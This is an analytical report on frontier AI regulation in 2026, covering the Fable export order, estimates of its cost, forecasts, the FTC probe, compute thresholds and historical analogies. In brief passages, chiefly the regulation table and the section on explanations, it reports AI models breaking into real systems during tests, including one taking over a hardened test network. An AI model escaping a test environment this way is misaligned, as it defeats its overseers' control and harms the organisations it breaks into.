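*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. A restriction on one model would stop only part of that revenue, because customers can switch to the company's other models, as they could in June. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus models.

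Suppose a new flagship model would bring in 40% of a company's revenue, and every customer switches to a model at half the price. The company then loses 20% of its revenue, or about $36.5 million a day. The 40% is assumed, as are the probabilities and the $20 million compliance cost in this table.

| Case | Assumed probability | Loss if it happens, before compliance | Expected loss, with compliance |
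|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day withdrawal | 10% | $657 million | $86 million |
| 30-day delay | 30% | $1.1 billion | $349 million |
| 90-day delay | 5% | $3.3 billion | $184 million |

The 30-day delay has the highest assumed probability because the government already asks developers for up to 30 days of access for testing under Executive Order 14409. A developer that plans for those tests could lose less than 30 days.

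The actual loss in June was probably below $657 million. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites Anthropic's own figure of $47 billion for annualised revenue in May, or about $129 million a day. Losing 20% of that for 18 days would cost $464 million. But Fable was only three days old, so few customers can have depended on it yet. Losing 5% would cost $116 million.

Doubling the probability, the days or the daily loss has the same effect on the result before compliance costs, so the input that is hardest to estimate matters most. The next table shows how the result for the 30-day delay changes when one input varies at a time.

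| Input | Low and high assumptions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% to 60% | $53 million to $677 million |
| Share of revenue lost | 5% to 40% | $102 million to $677 million |
| Days | 15 to 60 | $184 million to $677 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million to $100 million | $334 million to $429 million |

The probability of a restriction has the widest range because the record is so short. The US government is publicly known to have restricted releases twice in 2026, through the order against Anthropic's two models and the request to limit GPT-5.6. If there were 20 comparable releases that year, the observed rate would be 10%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. That interval understates the uncertainty because it treats the two cases as independent, though they came in the same month and involved many of the same officials.

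Delaying a frontier model's release is costly because the model sells at a premium for only a short time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra about 130 days later. If a model is its company's best for 130 days and its successor arrives on schedule, a 30-day delay removes 23% of that time and a 90-day delay removes 69%. A medicine with ten years of patent protection left would lose less than 3% of that time from a 90-day delay. The company loses less if the successor is late too, or if the government delays rivals for just as long.

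Much of the cost also continues while a model is off the market. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $70 billion to computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, or about $192 million a day. The company could use some idle machines for research or for its other models but would still have to pay for them.

The formula leaves out customers who never come back and the effect of a precedent. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted in June that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models around the world. A permanent limit on foreign sales would therefore matter far more to investors than 18 lost days.

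### Bets on Fable's return

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 79 cents implies a probability of about 79%. Traders began betting on Fable's return almost as soon as it disappeared. Octagon AI (2026), a research service, compared the market's prices with estimates from its own model.

| Forecast date | Will Fable return... | Market | Octagon's model | Outcome |
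|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 14 | before June 20? | 79% | 68.5% | No |
| June 14 | before July 1? | 80% | 70% | No |
| June 23 | before July 1? | 36% | 16.9% | No |
| June 23 | before July 10? | 55% | 28.9% | Yes |
| June 23 | before July 17? | 74% | 52.9% | Yes |

The Brier score is one way to grade these forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the questions in the table, the market scored 0.63 on June 14, far worse than always saying 50%, and 0.13 on June 23. Octagon's model scored 0.48 and 0.25 on the same dates. All five questions depend on one event, so the scores are weak evidence of who would do better next time.

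The June 14 prices were also odd because together they implied only a 1% chance that Fable would return between June 20 and June 30, although talks could easily have taken that long. Prices like these can persist in a thin market, where few people trade and nobody has enough money at stake to correct them. Octagon's own analysis was inconsistent too, calling a return by June 20 "extremely improbable" while reporting its model's estimate of 68.5%.

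The outcome of a bet also depends on its exact wording. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable on July 1. A trader who correctly predicted that the government would lift the order in June could still have lost a bet that Fable would return "before July 1".

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made the opposite mistake of being too pessimistic. On June 18 its median date for Fable's return was July 22, with an 80% range from late June to January 31, 2027. Five days later it moved the median to July 9. In a separate forecast for US users, FutureSearch gave only a 10% chance of a return after August 28. It reasoned that if talks failed, new identity checks due around July 8 would let Anthropic readmit Americans while keeping foreigners out.

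### Forecasts of company value and new law

FutureSearch also estimated the order's effect on Anthropic's business by running the same forecasts before and after it. The chance of a share sale before May 21, 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing, which left a 10% chance of a lower value, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, while the median hardly changed. The pessimistic estimate recovered to around $720 billion after Commerce lifted the order. But FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

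This method is more informative than the simple formula because it allows for a small chance of a very large loss, but it is still one forecaster's judgement. Anthropic sold its shares on November 18, about four weeks before FutureSearch's median date, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The final test of the valuation forecast comes in February 2027.

Forecasts of federal AI law are harder to grade. After the midterms, Transformer judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, but "much more likely" could describe a rise from 2% to 10% or from 30% to 60%. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance of each step, so that anyone who disagrees can say which estimate they think is wrong. For illustration, if the House has an 80% chance of passing a frontier bill in 2027, the Senate then has a 40% chance of passing it, and the bill then has a 50% chance of becoming law, the overall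 chance is 16%.

Earlier predictions about regulation have a mixed record. Dean Ball's warning about prior approval looked right at first. But the forecast of how many models would pass 10^26 operations by the end of 2025 appears to have been too high, so an investor who used it would have overestimated how many models the state laws covered.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Developers also face risk from existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety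 probe*, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies regardless of how much compute was used to train a model and doesn't require a catastrophe. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can seek an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek large penalties. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated such an order.

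Most of this risk would enter the formula as compliance cost. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that oversees the White House's voluntary commitments, so a company that annoys one body may well have trouble with the other.

### How investors reacted in November

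The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. The last worry is about regulation, but it concerns buildings and electricity more than limits on models.

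Anthropic's share sale two weeks later suggests the opposite. Ortutay reports that some investors were nervous about a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress, a possible AI bubble and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. Yet Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. They opened 34% higher the next day, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $2 trillion, above the $1.84 trillion top of FutureSearch's 80% range in June.

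Investors may have thought a crackdown was unlikely, or expected growth to outweigh it. Some may have thought strict rules would protect a large company from new competitors. The sale also covered only about 5% of Anthropic's shares, so the most enthusiastic buyers could set the price while more cautious investors stayed away.

A better test would compare the change in a developer's share price with the changes at similar companies in the hours after an unexpected government decision. This was impossible for the June order because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded. Anthropic now is, so if officials restrict one of its models again, this comparison should give a quick but noisy estimate of how much investors expect the restriction to cost the company.

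## Does regulation tighten as models become more capable?

Governments did not tighten their rules every year from 2023 to 2026, although developers kept releasing more capable models each year. The table lists the main changes in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Predictability is how well a developer could tell in advance what the government would require.

| Date | Capability or incident in view | Government action | Coverage | Burden | Predictability |
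|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–October 2023 | GPT-4, and fears about its successors | US voluntary commitments, then Biden's reporting order | Wider: future models above 10^26 operations | Slightly higher | Higher: a public threshold |
| November 2023 | Same | UK sets up a testing institute | No legal coverage | Slightly higher: voluntary tests | Little change |
| August 2024 | Same | EU AI Act enters into force | Wider: models above 10^25 | Higher, from August 2025 | Higher |
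| September 2024 | No new incident | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | No change | No change | Little change |
| January–May 2025 | Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and China's DeepSeek-R1 | US revokes Biden's order and drops its export rule on weights | Narrower | Lower | Higher on paper, since few federal rules remained |
| February–June 2025 | Same | UK delays its AI bill | No change | No change | Lower: no date for the law |
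| August–December 2025 | Models that might help weapon makers | EU duties begin; California and New York sign frontier laws | Wider | Higher, mostly paperwork | Higher |
| June 2, 2026 | Mythos Preview finds thousands of software flaws | US order sets up voluntary early access | Wider: models above a secret cyber threshold | Slightly higher | Lower |
| June–July 2026 | A weakness in Fable's safeguards; GPT-5.6's hacking ability | US export order against Anthropic, and a request to limit OpenAI's launch | Three models | Much higher, for a few weeks | Much lower |
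| August 2, 2026 | None: the EU had fixed the date in 2024 | EU gains the power to fine developers and recall models | No change | Higher | Higher |
| September–December 2026 | Models enter real systems during tests | US accord, demand for incident reports and deadlines for audits | Six signatories; reports from all AI companies | Slightly higher | Mixed: dates but no penalties |
| November–December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a hardened test network | UK puts an international deal ahead of its own bill | No change | No change | Little change |

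### Where the claim holds and where it fails

In 2023 governments acted before models had the abilities that worried them. Biden's threshold was higher than any known model had reached, and no major AI-driven attack had happened. Officials were reacting to how fast models had improved and to what developers expected from the next ones.

The link between capability and regulation is more direct in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the Trump administration, which had repealed Biden's order, was soon planning its own tests. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, saying that future models should be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That is close to the reasoning behind licensing, although the order Trump signed in June made the tests voluntary.

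But models also improved in 2025, enough that three leading developers added safeguards against the use of their models to make weapons. The US government dropped its rules anyway, and the UK government postponed its bill. Even the international summits changed their name, as CSIS points out, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

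Some governments still tightened regulation while others retreated. The EU's duties for frontier models began on schedule in August 2025, and two large American states passed laws, though these were milder than the bills their legislatures had first passed.

### Growing harm, and rules that expand

One reason to expect tighter rules is that more capable models can do more damage. Suppose a testing rule costs developers $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack from 2% to 1%. The rule is worth its cost only if such an attack would do more than $10 billion in damage. It would therefore become worthwhile if, as models improved, the damage they could help cause rose from $1 billion to $50 billion.

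This reasoning assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders use the same models to repair software quickly, attacks may not become more damaging. But repairs probably won't keep pace everywhere, because a hospital with old software can't fix it as fast as Google can.

Rules may also expand for reasons unrelated to danger. Loesel (2026) uses China as a warning in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. China made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments for public generative AI in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing.

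The American record does not fit this pattern well, since Trump ended Biden's reporting system after less than 15 months. A Chinese regulator has much less reason to fear an election or an independent court. Loesel could answer that the repeal didn't last. He wrote that the White House was considering a review 16 months later that looked similar and was "arguably more intrusive".

### How many models the thresholds will catch

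A rule with a fixed compute threshold tightens over time, even if no official changes it, because more models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how quickly this will happen. They extrapolated from Epoch AI's database of notable models to estimate the total computing power that developers would use for training each year. They then assumed that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they had in the past, simulated many possible sets of releases, and counted the models above each threshold.

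Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method but presents three scenarios, which differ in how much companies invest and how many of them stay near the frontier. Both forecasts cover the American threshold of 10^26.

| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^26, median | Range |
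|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90% range) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 (low and high scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (low and high scenarios) |

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Most of the growth in coverage therefore comes from keeping the threshold fixed.

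Epoch AI's forecast, like Kumar and Manning's, looks too high so far. Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but CSIS counted three in May 2026. Part of the shortfall may come from poor data, since developers rarely publish their training compute. An older Epoch AI list, ending in mid-2025, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. CSIS puts GPT-4.5 above 10^26 and leaves out Opus 4. Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could move either model across 10^26.

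Wider coverage can also weaken enforcement. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, about two for each of the roughly 18 models above the threshold. With 165 models and no new staff, each person would watch four or five. The European Commission could avoid this by raising the threshold, but that would undo the automatic tightening.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Governments have usually wanted control of technologies that could decide wars. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, applies this to AI. It predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

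Aschenbrenner expected models to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. He predicted that the first terrifying demonstrations would follow, perhaps a model that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories might add to the alarm. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compared this to the response to Covid in March 2020, which was late and crude but dramatic.

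He thought people who proposed licences and safety standards were making a category error, because no government would leave a decisive weapon to a start-up, and ordinary regulation would be too slow anyway. He was not predicting that licensing would gradually get stricter. If he is right, developers should expect security clearances and defence contracts more than compliance reports.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts against events up to May 21, 2026, and found that the technical ones had done much better than the political ones. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a government AI project. Export controls had loosened, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a 25% charge. *Situational Awareness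 a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the forecast of a government project as "Open" because its deadline has not passed.

Events in the months after Dubach's cut-off date fit Aschenbrenner's predictions better. Mythos had already given Washington roughly the hacking demonstration he expected, and the June export order was as abrupt and blunt as the Covid response he described. Trump later put the director of national intelligence in charge of the AI task force. But the leading developers are still competing private companies, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Investors would hardly have welcomed the sale if they expected the state to absorb the company.

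The forecast is also hard to test. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. By that standard, the $200 million defence contract that Dubach reports for Anthropic is already some evidence for the forecast. A fairer test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the government directs how the most capable models are built, not just whether they are tested before release.

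### Voters

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Hashim and colleagues mention another poll that found voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

Telling a pollster that you want guardrails commits you to nothing, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence. The public also favoured caution before the rules loosened. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down, but Trump still repealed Biden's order. By 2026 more politicians thought the issue was worth campaigning on, which probably matters more than the size of the majority.

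### Reasons the rules might not tighten

American officials' most common argument has been competition with China. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. After the restrictions of June 2026, the risk consultancy RANE warned that they could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in selling rival models abroad.

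But rivalry also produces restrictions. Lutnick gave fear of Chinese military users as one reason for the order against Fable and Mythos. China regulates AI too, if Loesel is right that its government can veto AI products before the public gets them.

Economic dependence could make governments more hesitant to restrict models. Switching off a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would be much harder than switching off Fable, which was three days old. But dependence is also why governments regulate large banks more strictly than small ones. They tightened those rules after the 2008 financial crisis because the banks' mistakes had hurt so many people.

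The industry also spends heavily on politics. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported in June that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, had put $43.3 million into congressional races while federal legislation stalled. That total includes spending by groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Lobbying has had more visible results in the states. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* describes New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, as severely weakened.

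Some companies say they want stricter rules. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and would also work on global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A company can favour regulation in general and still oppose a particular strict bill, as OpenAI did with SB 1047, so its position on the bills of 2027 will be better evidence of whether it wants stricter rules.

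Better safeguards might let governments treat a strong model like a weaker one. They helped Fable return and may have eased the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they don't deal with stolen weights or with accidents during testing. Officials also have to test a filter before they can rely on it, so safeguards may replace restrictions on release without removing the need for testing.

People also get used to abilities that once alarmed them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and free chatbots now write far better. A similar change happened faster in 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and by late November customers could use Astra, which had beaten a harder test. But people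 accepted GPT-2 because the harm they feared didn't happen. A single AI-driven attack that closed hospitals could quickly make hacking ability alarming again.

Open-weight models may be the hardest problem for anyone who expects tighter control. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* puts two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind the best closed models in mid-2026. A 30-day government test would use a third of a three-month lead, and a 90-day delay would use all of it. Once that lead is gone, restricting the closed model would mostly hurt its developer.

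One reader of the scorecard objected that the open models were too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. The scorecard's author replied that locking up the best models "buys time, not denial". Three months would still be useful to defenders, who could patch the flaws a closed model found before attackers could download a similar open model. The open models might also prompt stricter rules on publishing weights, although an American rule would not bind a Chinese company.

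### What else could explain the record

Capability rose throughout the period, so it can't explain by itself why American rules loosened in 2025 and tightened in 2026. It also can't explain why three governments treated the same models differently, since Mythos had the same capabilities in London, Brussels and Washington.

Elections best explain the deregulation of 2025, since Trump's party had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. But a change of party cannot explain why Trump reversed course in June 2026 and asked developers for early access to their models, because he was still president. The obvious candidate is Mythos. CSIS similarly finds that the administration's deregulation reaches its limits when a model crosses a threshold that voluntary schemes did not provide for.

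The approaching midterms may have added to the pressure for regulation. In February 2026, two months before Mythos, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were making AI regulation central to their campaigns. The Democrats won, but the president can veto their bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want heavier rules than the administration does, and sees this as an opening for a light law that deals with the main concerns. Deadlock seems at least as likely as such a compromise.

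Public incidents explain government action in the second half of 2026 better than elections do. The kill-switch bills, California's lawsuit, the EU's talk of a recall and the White House's demand for incident reports all followed the summer's break-ins. Washington toughened its language more than its rules. Basu summed up the September accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The task force then told developers, Stan reported, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it did not name a penalty.

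The effects of incidents and capability on regulation are hard to separate, because only a model that is good at hacking can break into a company during a test. The order of events helps a little, since the White House was worried about Mythos before any of the break-ins became public. Governments therefore do not need an accident before they act.

A government's relations with a company seem to affect whether it restricts a model by binding order or by request. In June 2026, Anthropic, which was in an open dispute with the Pentagon, received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. A clean comparison would need two equally capable models at the same stage of release, but Anthropic's Fable was already on sale and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not.

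### Genetic engineering and encryption

Governments have sometimes loosened rules while a technology became much more powerful. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried they might create a new disease. They voluntarily paused certain experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, issued strict guidelines that banned some experiments and required special laboratories for others.

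The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In one set of experiments to test the danger, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. No outbreak had occurred, and a growing biotechnology industry wanted fewer restrictions.

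The comparison with AI is weak because tests of recombinant DNA made the feared harm look less likely, while tests of frontier models have made the danger of hacking look more real. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, but private investors pay for frontier models. Although the rules on recombinant DNA loosened, Congress tightened controls on dangerous germs after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001.

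Encryption is a closer analogy to the open-weight problem. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and usually allowed exports only of products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a student in California found such a key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many values, far too many for anyone to search.

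The rule therefore forced American companies to sell foreigners products with weak encryption while competitors abroad sold strong ones. Online shopping also needed strong encryption, and a lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein raised the possibility that the Constitution protected source code as speech. In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products of any strength after a technical review.

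Encryption and frontier AI both involve software that spreads easily and foreign suppliers ready to replace American ones. But encryption mainly protects its users, so looser rules made ordinary businesses safer, while a model that finds software flaws also helps attackers. Frontier models are also easier to control, because training one takes a huge number of chips, which a government can restrict, whereas a good programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper. Open-weight models reduce that difference because people can download them instead of training their own.

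### Aviation and nuclear power

Accidents can lead to tighter rules, as they have in aviation. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Congress responded in 1958 by creating a single federal agency for air safety, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Sixty years later, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress strengthened the agency's control over the Boeing employees who did some of the safety certification on its behalf. The 737 MAX case is a warning for the White House accord, under which AI developers hire their own auditors.

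Even in aviation, Congress loosened some rules in 1978, when it let American airlines choose their own fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. Similarly, in 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not its rules for frontier models.

An accident can change the rules without killing many people. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but American regulators responded with new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. The break-in at Hugging Face had a weaker effect, and by early December 2026 it had not led to a binding federal safety law. Nuclear regulators already had a licensing system they could tighten, whereas Congress would have to create one for AI.

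Aviation accident investigators also have advantages that AI regulators lack. They can recover flight recorders, agree on a cause and order the same repair for every aircraft of that type, which may fly for another 30 years. A frontier model may be its developer's best for only a few months, so a lesson about one model can be out of date by the time an inquiry reports. Investigators could learn from air disasters because each one killed hundreds of people at most. If the worst AI accident could be much larger, governments can't safely wait for one before deciding which rules they need.
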